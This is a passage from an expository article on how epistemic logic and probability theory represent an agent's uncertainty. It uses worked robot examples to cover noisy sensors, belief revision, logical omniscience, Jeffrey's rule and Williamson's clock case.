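# Logic and probability as representations of an agent's uncertainty about its own observations and reasoning

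## What does it mean for an agent to know something, in logic and in probability?

Epistemic logic and probability theory are the two standard mathematical tools for describing what an agent takes to be true. An agent is any person, robot or computer program that takes in information and acts on it. Epistemic logic divides statements into those the agent knows and those it does not, while probability theory gives each statement a number from 0 to 1, the agent's degree of belief in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of knowledge began with the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and took its lasting shape in Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) had already given the classical form of the idea that an agent's degrees of belief can be seen in the bets it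 will accept.

Logic and probability both start from a list of the ways things might be. A robot that doesn't know which room of a four-room flat it is in can illustrate how each one works.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

A robot has a correct floor plan of a four-room flat but has lost track of which room it is in. The kitchen has a tiled floor and a window, the pantry has a tiled floor and no window, the bedroom has carpet and a window, and the closet has carpet and no window. Each room corresponds to one possible world, which is a complete way things might be, as far as the robot can tell. A world is complete if it specifies everything relevant to the problem. Here it can leave out facts such as the weather, but it must specify the room, its type of floor and whether it has a window.

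Suppose the robot can distinguish tile from carpet through its wheels without error, its camera is broken, and it is in the kitchen. The tiles rule out the bedroom and the closet, so the two remaining worlds are the kitchen and the pantry. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) defines knowledge as truth in all the worlds an agent considers possible, so the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the more it knows. If K means "the robot knows that", then K(the floor is tiled) is true, because the floor is tiled in both rooms. The robot does not know that there is a window, because the pantry has none.

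The full model also keeps the excluded rooms, because it specifies what the robot would know if it were somewhere else. In the bedroom, the robot could not tell the bedroom from the closet. The four worlds therefore fall into two groups, and the robot cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. K A is true at a world when A is true at every world in its group.

Five principles follow from this picture. In the symbols, ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not", and → for "if … then".

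| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution axiom | (K A ∧ K(A → B)) → K B | Whoever knows A, and knows "if A then B", also knows B |
| Truth axiom | K A → A | Whatever an agent knows is true |
| Positive introspection | K A → K K A | An agent that knows A knows that it knows A |
| Negative introspection | ¬K A → K ¬K A | An agent that does not know A knows that it does not |
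| Necessitation | from a proof of A, infer K A | An agent knows every theorem |

The robot example illustrates why each axiom holds. Distribution holds because if A and "if A then B" are both true in the kitchen and in the pantry, then B is true in both. The truth axiom holds because the room the robot is in is always one of the rooms it considers possible. Positive introspection holds because the robot would know that the floor is tiled whether it was in the kitchen or the pantry, so it knows that it knows this. Negative introspection holds because the robot would be unable to settle the question about the window in either room, so it knows that it doesn't know the answer.

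Necessitation allows the step from A to K A only when A is a theorem. Theorems hold in every world, so they hold in every world the robot still considers possible. The rule does not apply to ordinary facts, such as the kitchen having a window, which the robot does not know.

Logicians call the system with all these principles S5, and it is the usual logic of knowledge in computer science and game theory. Philosophers have objected to parts of it. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, and Timothy Williamson later argued that positive introspection also fails for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation. Distribution and necessitation are harder to give up. Fagin and colleagues show that both hold no matter which worlds the agent can tell apart, so anyone who defines knowledge by possible worlds in this way has to accept them.

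Belief differs from knowledge mainly in that it can be false. The usual logic of belief, KD45, drops the truth axiom and requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction. (K labels distribution, D consistency, and 4 and 5 the two kinds of introspection.) In the model, the worlds the agent considers possible may now exclude the real one, as long as at least one world is left. If a worn wheel reports tiles while the robot is in the bedroom, KD45 can describe the robot's false belief that it is on tiles, whereas S5 cannot. But KD45 adds no doubt to that belief, so the robot holds it as firmly as a robot with a good wheel would.

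### Degrees of belief as weights on the same worlds

In probability theory, the robot still considers the same four worlds, but it gives each one a weight. Before it has felt or heard anything, it might give 0.4 to the kitchen, 0.2 to the pantry, 0.3 to the bedroom and 0.1 to the closet. Its degree of belief in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where that statement is true. That gives 0.6 for a tiled floor and 0.7 for a window.

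Writing P for probability, the axioms are short:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, and so give every theorem probability 1. Some textbooks weaken the second axiom to cover only the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Others strengthen it to cover all necessary truths.

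To learn from an observation, the robot needs conditional probability. The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A ∧ B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. Rearranging the definition yields Bayes' rule. For a world w and an observation e,

P(w | e) = P(e | w) × P(w) / P(e),

where P(e) is the sum of P(e | w) × P(w) over all the worlds. The term P(e | w) is the likelihood: how probable the observation is if w is the true world. The standard rule for changing one's mind, conditionalization, tells the agent to adopt P(w | e) as its new degree of belief in w once it has observed e.

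Suppose the robot's microphone picks up a hum, perhaps from a refrigerator. A hum is very likely in the kitchen, fairly likely next door in the pantry, and rare elsewhere.

| Room | Weight before | Likelihood of a hum | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Pantry | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bedroom | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Closet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

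The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The hum rules out no room, so in the purely logical model the robot would have learned nothing about where it is. In the probabilistic model, its degree of belief in a tiled floor has risen from 0.6 to 0.92.

Bayes' rule also covers the error-free wheels. The likelihood of feeling tiles is 1 in the kitchen and the pantry and 0 in the other two rooms, so updating the original weights leaves two-thirds on the kitchen and one-third on the pantry. These are the same two worlds that remained in the logical model, because striking out a world amounts to reducing its weight to 0.

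People also speak of belief without numbers. One way to recover this from probability is threshold belief, where the agent believes a statement when its probability exceeds a fixed number c below 1. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Representations of Belief*). The axioms do not fix the value of c. If c is 0.9, the robot believes after the hum that it is on tiles, which it did not believe before. It does not believe that it is in the kitchen, although the kitchen is by far the most likely room. Like belief in KD45, threshold belief can be false.

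### Why the numbers should obey the axioms

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. It treats an agent's degree of belief in a statement as the highest price the agent will pay for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. If the statement is "the floor is tiled", the robot pays 51 cents for a bet that the floor is tiled and 51 cents for a bet that it isn't, $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the robot loses two cents whether or not the floor is tiled. If both numbers were 0.49 and the robot sold bets at those prices, a bookmaker could buy both for 98 cents and collect $1.

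A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. A general theorem shows that such a set exists for any betting prices that break the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. Critics reply that an agent can decline to bet, and that the same prices would guarantee it a gain if the bets ran the other way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. They also doubt that it is irrational for an agent to be less than certain of a logical truth whose proof it has never seen.

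A second argument does not involve money. The philosopher James Joyce (1998) proposed judging degrees of belief by their distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If distance is the sum of the squared errors, the pair 0.51 and 0.51 scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whether the floor is tiled or not, and the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5. The robot can therefore work out, before it checks the floor, that the coherent pair will be slightly closer to the truth. Joyce proved that, under certain conditions on the measure of distance, an incoherent set of degrees of belief always has an alternative that is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some. Coherent sets have no such alternative. Much of the later dispute is about Joyce's conditions.

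### Three sources of uncertainty

The robot was unsure after hearing the hum because it had too little information about its surroundings. Agents can also make mistakes or fall short because of problems in their own observations or reasoning.

One source of an agent's uncertainty is faulty observation. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque describe a robot whose sensor measures the distance to a wall as 3.1 metres. The reading should raise the robot's degree of belief that the wall is 3.1 metres away, but it does not guarantee that it is.

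Suppose the lost robot now has a complete and correct record of every turn and every metre since it left its charging dock. Together, the record and the floor plan determine which room it is in. While working through the record, the robot mistakes one left turn for a right and concludes that it is in the pantry when it is in the kitchen. The data were correct and the inference was faulty, so a better sensor would not have helped.

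The record may also run to thousands of entries, so that the robot has to move before it has worked through them all. The robot has made no mistake, but its inference is unfinished. This leaves it with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes it as uncertainty about the results of computations.

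### Logical omniscience

Weights on worlds are well suited to representing uncertainty from faulty observations. They are much less useful for the other two sources of uncertainty, because both logic and probability assume that the agent has already drawn every inference correctly. This assumption is called logical omniscience, which means knowing, or being certain of, every logical consequence of what one knows.

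In epistemic logic, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the proof. This can be derived in two steps. If B follows logically from A, then "if A then B" is a theorem, so the agent knows it by necessitation. If the agent also knows A, then it knows B by distribution. A robot that knows its record and its floor plan therefore knows, in this model, which room it is in, even if it still has many entries to read. Hintikka recognized this problem in 1962, writing that we cannot infer that a person knows q merely because q follows from something the person knows, since the person may not see the connection.

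Moving to probability does not remove the assumption. If B follows from A, then B is true in every world where A is true, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A). A robot that is certain of the record and the plan must therefore be certain of the room. The Dutch book argument supports the same requirement. Suppose that the robot, partway through its calculation, assigns probability 0.4 to the statement "if the record and the plan are right, this is the kitchen", which is a logical truth. A bookmaker can then pay the robot 40 cents for a bet that pays out a dollar if the statement is true, so the robot is certain to lose 60 cents. Bayes' rule also requires logical knowledge, because an agent must work out what each hypothesis implies about an observation before it can assign the observation a likelihood. Most of the models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of formal models of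 belief, numerical or not, require the agent to take the same attitude to any two logically equivalent sentences.

Logicians have tried to weaken the assumption. Hintikka (1978) allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions the agent has not noticed. Awareness logic instead treats K A as implicit knowledge, which becomes explicit only if the agent is also aware of A. Neither approach assigns a probability to a statement whose proof the agent has not yet found, and finding coherent probabilities for such statements is a separate problem.

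### Arithmetic and provability

Much of the work on that problem uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms settle whether a given huge number has an even number of prime factors, but an agent may lack the time to find out. PA can also express statements about its own proofs, because logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers. "The sentence A has a proof" then becomes a statement about numbers, written □A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) compares □ with the K of epistemic logic. Distribution, positive introspection and necessitation hold for both. The truth axiom also holds for K, but by Löb's theorem its counterpart for □, □A → A, is provable in PA only when A is.

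## What can an agent conclude from a sensor that is sometimes wrong?

The logic of knowledge can handle an inexact sensor if its error has a known limit. If a distance sensor is never wrong by more than 2 metres and it reads 3.0, the robot knows that the wall is between 1 and 5 metres away. Bacchus and colleagues start from this logical treatment and add probabilities, because logic alone cannot represent the support that agreeing readings give each other. The logical treatment also fails if the sensor's error can exceed the assumed limit.

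### Readings as actions

Bacchus and colleagues wrote their model in the situation calculus, a logical language that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s for describing how actions change the world. In this language, actions are terms, so they can be named inside formulas as numbers can. The expression do(a, s) names the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A situation is therefore a starting state plus a list of the actions done since, and the situations the robot cannot rule out are its possible worlds.

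Each action leads to exactly one new situation, which seems to leave no room for error. Bacchus and colleagues make room by giving the act of sensing two arguments: sense(x, y) is the action of reading x when the true distance is y. The robot chooses neither number. It switches the sensor on, one of these actions happens, and the robot sees x but not y. Two axioms describe the sensor:

- **Precondition.** sense(x, y) is possible only if y is the true distance and x differs from y by at most c, the largest possible error.
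- **Indistinguishability.** The robot cannot tell sense(x, y) from sense(x, y′), because both show the same reading.

After a reading, the robot checks each world it previously considered possible. It keeps a world if an action it cannot distinguish from the real one could have happened there. Suppose the error bound c is 2 metres and the reading is 3.0. The robot keeps a world with the wall at 4 metres, because sense(3.0, 4) is possible there. It drops a world with the wall at 6 metres, because sense(3.0, 6) would mean an error of 3 metres, which is more than c allows.

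Movement works the same way, with one argument for the distance the robot tries to move and another for the distance it covers. Unlike a reading, a move can make the robot's knowledge less precise. If the robot knows its position to within *a* metres and then makes a move with an error of up to *b* metres, it knows its new position only to within *a* + *b* metres.

### Why agreement counts for nothing

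In Bacchus and colleagues' central example, a robot measures a distance with a sensor whose error is at most 2, and the readings range from 2.8 to 3.1. The reading of 2.8 rules out every distance above 4.8, and the reading of 3.1 rules out every distance below 1.1, so the robot knows that the distance lies in the interval [1.1, 4.8]. Any number of further readings of 3.0 would leave this interval unchanged, because each rules out only distances below 1.0 or above 5.0.

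Most people would take such a cluster as good evidence that the wall is about 3 metres away. The logical model cannot express this because it only classes each world as possible or impossible, and a world with the wall at 4.7 metres is still possible. Oddly, the robot would learn more from a reading that disagreed with the others, such as 4.9, which would narrow the interval to [2.9, 4.8].

### When the error bound is false

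Now suppose the sensor reads 3.0 and then 7.5 while the robot stands still. The first reading allows distances from 1.0 to 5.0 and the second allows distances from 5.5 to 9.5, so no possible world is left. Every statement then counts as known, because no world is left in which it could be false. The robot "knows" both that the wall is 3 metres away and that it isn't. Later readings cannot fix this, because the update only removes worlds.

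The model treats the bound on a sensor's error as an axiom, but a real sensor's error can exceed it. A designer could choose a bound so wide that no reading would ever violate it, but then the readings would rule out very little. A sonar that returns a random number once in a thousand readings has no useful error bound.

A single wrong reading can leave an agent with no world it considers possible. *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* (Ma, Liu and Miller, 2012) describes a robot in Room 1 of a two-room building with all the lights off. The robot considers two worlds possible. In the true one, it is in Room 1 and both lights are off, and in the other, it is in Room 2 and both lights are on. Its light sensor wrongly reports that the light is on, so the robot discards the true world. Its room sensor then correctly reports Room 1, which contradicts the only world left.

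### Belief revision

Logicians usually respond to this problem by letting the robot withdraw beliefs. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Non-monotonic logics lack this property, so an agent can assume by default that a reading is right and withdraw the assumption when something contradicts it. The theory of belief revision is about which beliefs an agent should give up when it accepts a new one that conflicts with them.

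In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues rank the possible situations by plausibility, and their agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. If an observation rules those out, the agent believes what is true in the next most plausible situations. Jin and Thielscher (2004) point out in *Representing Beliefs in the Fluent Calculus* that observations can still rule out every situation, as happens to the robot in the two-room building.

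Ma and colleagues avoid the collapse by never discarding a world. They give each world a number, with 0 for the most plausible. After a reading, the most plausible world that fits it moves to 0, and every world that conflicts with it moves to a higher number. The faulty light reading therefore only raises the true world's number, and the correct room reading returns it to 0.

This robot recovers from errors, but it cannot weigh one reading against many. Only worlds that fit the latest reading can have the number 0, so the robot always believes the latest reading. If a hundred readings show that the light is on and the next one shows it is off, the robot believes it is off. Ma and colleagues prove that the robot will be right almost all the time if errors are very rare. For less reliable sensors, they prove only a minimum for the share of the time it is right in the long run. This minimum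 is the product of the accuracies of the readings needed to identify the true world. The two-room example needs three readings, one of the room and one of each light. If each is right 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and repeating the readings does not raise it.

Most theories of belief revision require the agent to end up believing what it has just observed, which is known as the success postulate. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998), in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, argue that this requirement is often undesirable when observations are noisy. Friedman and Halpern (2001), in *Belief Revision*, add that researchers have often proposed such postulates without specifying the kind of situation they are meant for. Other revision theories allow for misperception. In Hunter and Delgrande's *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*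 (2006), the agent gives a numerical plausibility to every action and every state at each moment, which already goes some way towards probability.

### Adding weights and likelihoods

Bacchus and colleagues give each possible world a weight and each action a likelihood. The likelihood of sense(3.1, 3.0), for example, is the probability that the sensor reads 3.1 when the true distance is 3.0. If action a turns world w into world w′, the update rule is

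weight of w′ = weight of w × likelihood of a in w.

A world gets weight 0 if the robot can rule it out on logical grounds. The new weights may not add up to 1, so the robot divides them by their total to get its degrees of belief. The result matches Bayes' rule if the reading depends only on the quantity being measured and sensing changes nothing else.

A robot has a sensor that reports distance in whole metres. The reading is right with probability 0.6, one metre too low with probability 0.2 and one metre too high with probability 0.2. The robot starts with equal weights on the distances from 1 to 10 metres, and the sensor gives a reading of 3 metres three times in a row.

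| True distance | Likelihood of reading 3 | Belief after one reading | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading of 3 multiplies the weight of a true distance of 3 by 0.6 and the weights of 2 and 4 by 0.2, so the weight of 3 triples relative to each of the others. After n such readings, the degree of belief in 3 is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 2), which approaches 1 without reaching it. In the purely logical model with an error bound of 1, the robot would know after the first reading that the distance was 2, 3 or 4 and would learn nothing from the other two readings.

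Contrary readings also change the degree of belief. If the third reading is 4 instead of 3, the degree of belief in 3 falls from 0.82 to 0.75, whereas a robot that always believed its latest reading would switch to 4. The robot's prior beliefs also matter. In one of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, the robot starts with a degree of belief of 1/2 that it is at position 10 and 1/8 for each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is right half the time and otherwise off by one. After a reading of 11, the robot still considers 10 the most likely position, with probability 4/7 against 2/7 for 11. A second reading of 11 makes the two positions equally likely, at 4/9 each.

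These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If a faulty sensor instead repeated its first reading, the second and third readings of 3 would be certain in every remaining world, and the degree of belief in 3 would stay at 0.60. The model can represent such a sensor because each situation contains the history of earlier readings, and the likelihood can depend on that history.

Unlike sensing, noisy movement makes a robot less certain of its position. In another of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, the robot has a degree of belief of 0.62 that it is at position 11. It tries to move forward one unit and then back one unit, and each move may be off by one. Its degree of belief that it is at 11 drops to 0.33, with the rest spread over positions from 8 to 14. Another sensor reading of 11 raises it to 0.58. Planning when to stop and take a reading is much harder than updating the degrees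 of belief.

Even with weights, a false error bound can leave the robot unable to draw a useful conclusion, as in the logical model. The table gives zero likelihood to errors of more than one metre. If the sensor reads 3 and then 8, every world ends up with weight 0, and the robot's degree of belief is undefined (zero divided by zero).

It can avoid this if every reading has at least a small likelihood in every world. Suppose the sensor behaves as before nine times in ten, and otherwise returns a random whole number from 1 to 10. After two readings of 3, the degree of belief in 3 is 0.81. A stray reading of 8 lowers it only to 0.79, because one faulty reading of 8 is far more likely than two faulty readings of 3.

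### Seeing a book and there being a book

The robot also has to be careful about what it thinks it has learned. Bacchus and colleagues describe a room that may or may not contain a book and whose light may be on or off. The robot gives the four combinations equal weight. Its camera, which can detect the book only if the light is on, detects the book.

| World | Weight before | Likelihood of seeing the book | Belief after seeing the book | Belief conditional on there being a book |
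|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, light on | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Book, light off | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No book, light on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No book, light off | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot sees a book, it should condition on the statement "I saw a book". It could not have seen the book in the dark, so it should then be certain that the light is on. If it conditions only on "there is a book", its degree of belief that the light is on stays at one half. The update rule gives the right answer because it uses the probability of seeing a book in each possible state of the world, which can depend on anything in that state, including the light. The rule assumes that the robot is sure what its camera or display showed, even if it is unsure what that means.

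### What logic still contributes

The update rule is close to what engineers already use in robotics, but the logical language requires less to be specified in advance than two standard probabilistic tools do. A Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements, starts from a full probability distribution, and a Bayesian network needs a list of which variables depend on which. Belle and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, stress that the logical model requires neither. Its axioms can restrict the initial weights without fixing them, and whatever follows from the axioms then holds for every set of weights they allow.

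This makes it possible to use "or" between probabilistic statements. In one of Belle and Levesque's examples, either the distance to a wall is equally likely to be 2 or 3, or it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the designer does not know which description is right. The degree of belief that the distance is at most 3 is 1 under the first description and 0.3 under the second, so the designer can conclude only that it is at least 0.3. If the sensor from the table then reads 3, the degree of belief under the second description rises to 0.8, and the designer can conclude that it is at least 0.8 without choosing between the descriptions.

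The language also has the quantifiers "all" and "some", so a designer can write that every package in a room is fragile without knowing which packages are there. Quantifiers can also range over past situations. For example, after moving towards the wall, Belle and Levesque's robot can be certain that it was more than 1 metre away just before the move.

The likelihood of an error can depend on conditions that the logical language describes. Bacchus and colleagues describe a robot whose movement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary floors and 2.4 on slippery ones. Belle and Levesque describe a sonar that becomes much less accurate below freezing. Each possible world specifies the temperature, so widely scattered readings raise the robot's degree of belief that the room is cold.

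The model also distinguishes knowledge from certainty. Suppose the axioms rule out sensor errors above 2, and the likelihoods give zero probability to errors above 1. After a reading of 11, the robot knows that it is not at position 8. It also assigns position 9 a degree of belief of 0, but it does not know that it isn't there, because the axioms allow an error of 2.

This freedom makes the calculations harder. Belle writes in *Logic, Probability and Action*, a survey of this research, that it is not clear how to compute beliefs effectively when the distribution itself is uncertain.

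### Continuous distances

Bacchus and colleagues calculate degrees of belief by adding up the weights of separate worlds, so their model cannot directly represent a distance that may be any real number. They round distances instead, so that 3.1 stands for everything between 3.05 and 3.15. Belle and Levesque replace the sum with an integral.

An integral has to range over numbers, but situations are histories. Belle and Levesque therefore assume exactly one initial situation for each combination of values of the measured quantities, and they integrate over those values. They cannot do this directly for later situations, because different histories can lead to the same values. For example, a robot that tries to move 4 metres towards a wall will end up touching it whether it started 3 metres away or 4. So they always integrate over the starting values and trace each one forward through the robot's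 actions.

In their main example, the distance is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 12 metres, so the degree of belief that it is at most 9 metres is 0.7. The sonar's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres. One reading of 5 metres raises the degree of belief above 0.97, and a second raises it above 0.99.

Movement can turn a continuous distribution into one that is partly discrete. If the robot moves 4 metres towards the wall before taking any readings, every world where it started between 2 and 4 metres away ends with the robot at the wall. The exact distance 0 now has probability 0.2, although every exact distance had probability 0 before. If the robot then backs away by 4 metres, the exact distance 4 has probability 0.2 instead. The modeller doesn't need to specify any of this separately, because it follows from the axioms about movement.

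When all the errors and the robot's initial beliefs follow normal distributions, the robot only needs to track a mean and a variance to update its beliefs. Bacchus and colleagues note that this is Kalman filtering, which is therefore a special case of their model.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The update rule requires an error profile for every sensor, which gives the likelihood of each reading in each possible world. Bacchus and colleagues leave it to the user to supply these profiles. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected to this sort of requirement in 1969, arguing that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is "not ordinarily available", so a formalism that requires it is inadequate. Belle and Levesque quote this passage at the start of their paper.

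The objection is serious because a robot with the wrong profile can become confident of something false. If a sensor always reads one metre too high and the robot doesn't know this, repeated readings will make it nearly certain of the wrong distance. Another problem arises when the robot assumes that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it starts with no idea of the distance, readings of 3.0 and 7.5 metres give an estimate of 5.25 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Two readings of 3.0 metres would give an estimate of 3.0 with the same standard deviation. The robot is equally confident in both cases, even though the disagreement in the first should make it suspect that the sensor is broken.

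The objection also applies to the purely logical model, because its error bound is a claim about the sensor that someone has to supply. Claiming that the error never exceeds 2 metres is stronger than claiming that it rarely does, and a single reading can refute the stronger claim.

Many sensors' error rates can be measured. Ma and colleagues note that a sensing device's accuracy can be found by training. An engineer can take a thousand readings at a known distance and count the errors. The results will apply only if the sensor is later used in similar conditions.

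A rough profile may also be good enough. Suppose the designer of the whole-metre sensor knows only that it is right with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and that its errors are equally likely to be one metre too high or one metre too low. Three readings of 3 then justify a degree of belief between 0.80 and 0.98 that the true value is 3. This range is less precise than the 0.93 in the table, but much more informative than any conclusion the logical model allows.

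The robot can also be uncertain about how good its sensor is. Suppose it initially considers it equally likely that the sensor behaves as in the table or that it is broken and returns random whole numbers from 1 to 10. Three readings of 3 raise its degree of belief that the sensor works to 0.96, because a broken sensor would rarely return the same number three times. Readings of 3, 8 and 5 would show that it is broken. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, in *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, develop a related idea in which agents use plausibility instead of probability to revise their beliefs about how their own sensing works. Someone still has to list the ways a sensor might behave and give each one a starting weight. Belle observes that research on these languages has focused more on making reasoning tractable than on how an agent could learn its models.

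## What if the agent is unsure what it has observed?

Bayes' rule needs an observation that the agent is sure of, such as "the display showed 3". But a glimpse in poor light can change the agent's beliefs without making the agent certain of any statement.

### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a chapter titled "Probability Kinematics". In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. This changes the observer's degrees of belief about the cloth's colour, but the observer is still unsure what colour it is. The observer also wonders whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, and thinks violet cloth sells better than green or blue.

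| Colour | Belief before | Belief after | Chance of sale if this colour | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The degree of belief in a sale falls from 0.56 to 0.42, because the cloth is now much less likely to be violet. In general, let E₁, …, Eₙ be statements of which exactly one is true, such as the three colours. Jeffrey's rule is

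P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

If one of the Eᵢ gets probability 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Jeffrey's rule is valid only if the observation leaves every P(A | Eᵢ) unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives two requirements for ordinary conditionalization. The agent must fully believe the statement it conditions on, and the statement's relevance to everything else must stay the same. Jeffrey's rule drops only the first requirement.

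Rigidity fails if the candle also shows a stain, because the chance that the cloth will sell if it is green is then no longer 0.4. It also fails for the camera that can detect a book only when the light is on. Suppose a blurred image raises the robot's degree of belief in a book to 0.9. If the robot applies Jeffrey's rule to "book" and "no book", its degree of belief that the light is on stays at 0.5, even though the image is also evidence that the light is on. The robot must instead apply the rule to the four combinations of book or no book with light on or off.

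A defender of Bayes' rule might say that the observer can be certain of how the cloth looked and condition on that. Jeffrey replied that the observer may have no sentence that describes the look exactly. To use Bayes' rule, the observer would also have needed a probability for that exact look before lighting the candle.

### Virtual evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1988) used a different method, known as virtual evidence, in which the observer reports only how strongly the look favours each colour over the others. The report is a ratio of likelihoods, and the agent multiplies its old probabilities by it, as in Bayes' rule.

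The candlelight example fits this method too. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives likelihoods for green, blue and violet in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3. An agent who starts from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 and updates on these likelihoods ends up with 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

The two methods give different results when someone else uses the report. Suppose a merchant knows that most of the stock is violet and starts from 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Applying the ratio gives the merchant 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. If the merchant instead adopts the observer's new probabilities by Jeffrey's rule, the result is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which no longer reflects what the merchant knows about the stock.

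### When the order of updates matters

Suppose a cloth is equally likely to be green or blue, and the observer looks at it twice. One look, taken alone, would raise the probability of green to 0.8, and the other would raise it to 0.6. These correspond to likelihood ratios of 4:1 and 3:2.

| Form of the two reports | Stronger look first | Weaker look first |
|---|---|---|
| New probabilities of green, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
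| Likelihood ratios, 4 : 1 and 3 : 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With new probabilities, the last report simply replaces the one before. With ratios, the reports multiply to 6 : 1 in either order.

The order of updates can matter even when the two reports answer different questions. The lost robot in the four-room flat started with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. If it first sets its degree of belief in a tiled floor to 0.9 and then sets that in a window to 0.2, it ends with 0.92 for tiles and 0.20 for a window. In the reverse order, it ends with 0.90 and 0.18. The second update changes the result of the first because floors and windows are slightly correlated in this flat. If they were independent, the order would make no difference.

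Some philosophers saw this as a defect, since the order of the evidence should not affect what it supports. Hartry Field (1978) rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that each experience multiplies the odds by a fixed factor instead of setting a fixed probability, which makes the order irrelevant. Daniel Garber (1980) objected that an observer could then become nearly certain by looking repeatedly. If each glance multiplies the odds of green by 4, three identical glances would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.98, even if the second and third added nothing new. Multiplying is right only if the errors are independent, and they are not when a faulty sensor repeats its first reading.

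Carl Wagner (2002) showed that Jeffrey's rule gives the same result for two experiences in either order if each changes the odds by the same factors whether it comes first or second. The cloth example doesn't meet this condition. An experience that raises the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.6 is weak evidence for green, while one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 is evidence against green. The 0.6 therefore describes different evidence in the two orders, so we should expect the results to differ.

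Jeffrey's rule suits a report that already takes everything into account, such as the agent's own considered opinion after looking. Virtual evidence suits a report about the new evidence alone, such as the output of a colour sensor that has no information about the stock. Confusing the two can produce the wrong probability. Suppose a colleague who also started at 0.30 for green looks at the cloth and says "I'm 70% sure it's green". If that is the colleague's final opinion, the agent should move to 0.70. Treating it as a likelihood ratio of 7 : 3 would give 0.50, because the agent would count the low starting probability twice.

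### The unmarked clock

Jeffrey's observer is unsure about the cloth but may still be sure what to believe about it. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) describes an agent that is also unsure what to believe. The agent looks from a distance at a clock with a blank dial and one hand, which can point to any of many equally spaced positions. The agent cannot see well enough to tell neighbouring positions apart.

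Suppose the dial has 60 positions, and the agent can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 17, the agent can rule out every position except 16, 17 and 18. It gives these three equal weight because it started with equal weights on the whole dial. Let H be the statement that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18.

| True position | Positions the agent cannot rule out | Probability of H on its evidence |
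|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14, 15, 16 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 15, 16, 17 | 2/3 |
| 17 | 16, 17, 18 | 1 |
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 2/3 |
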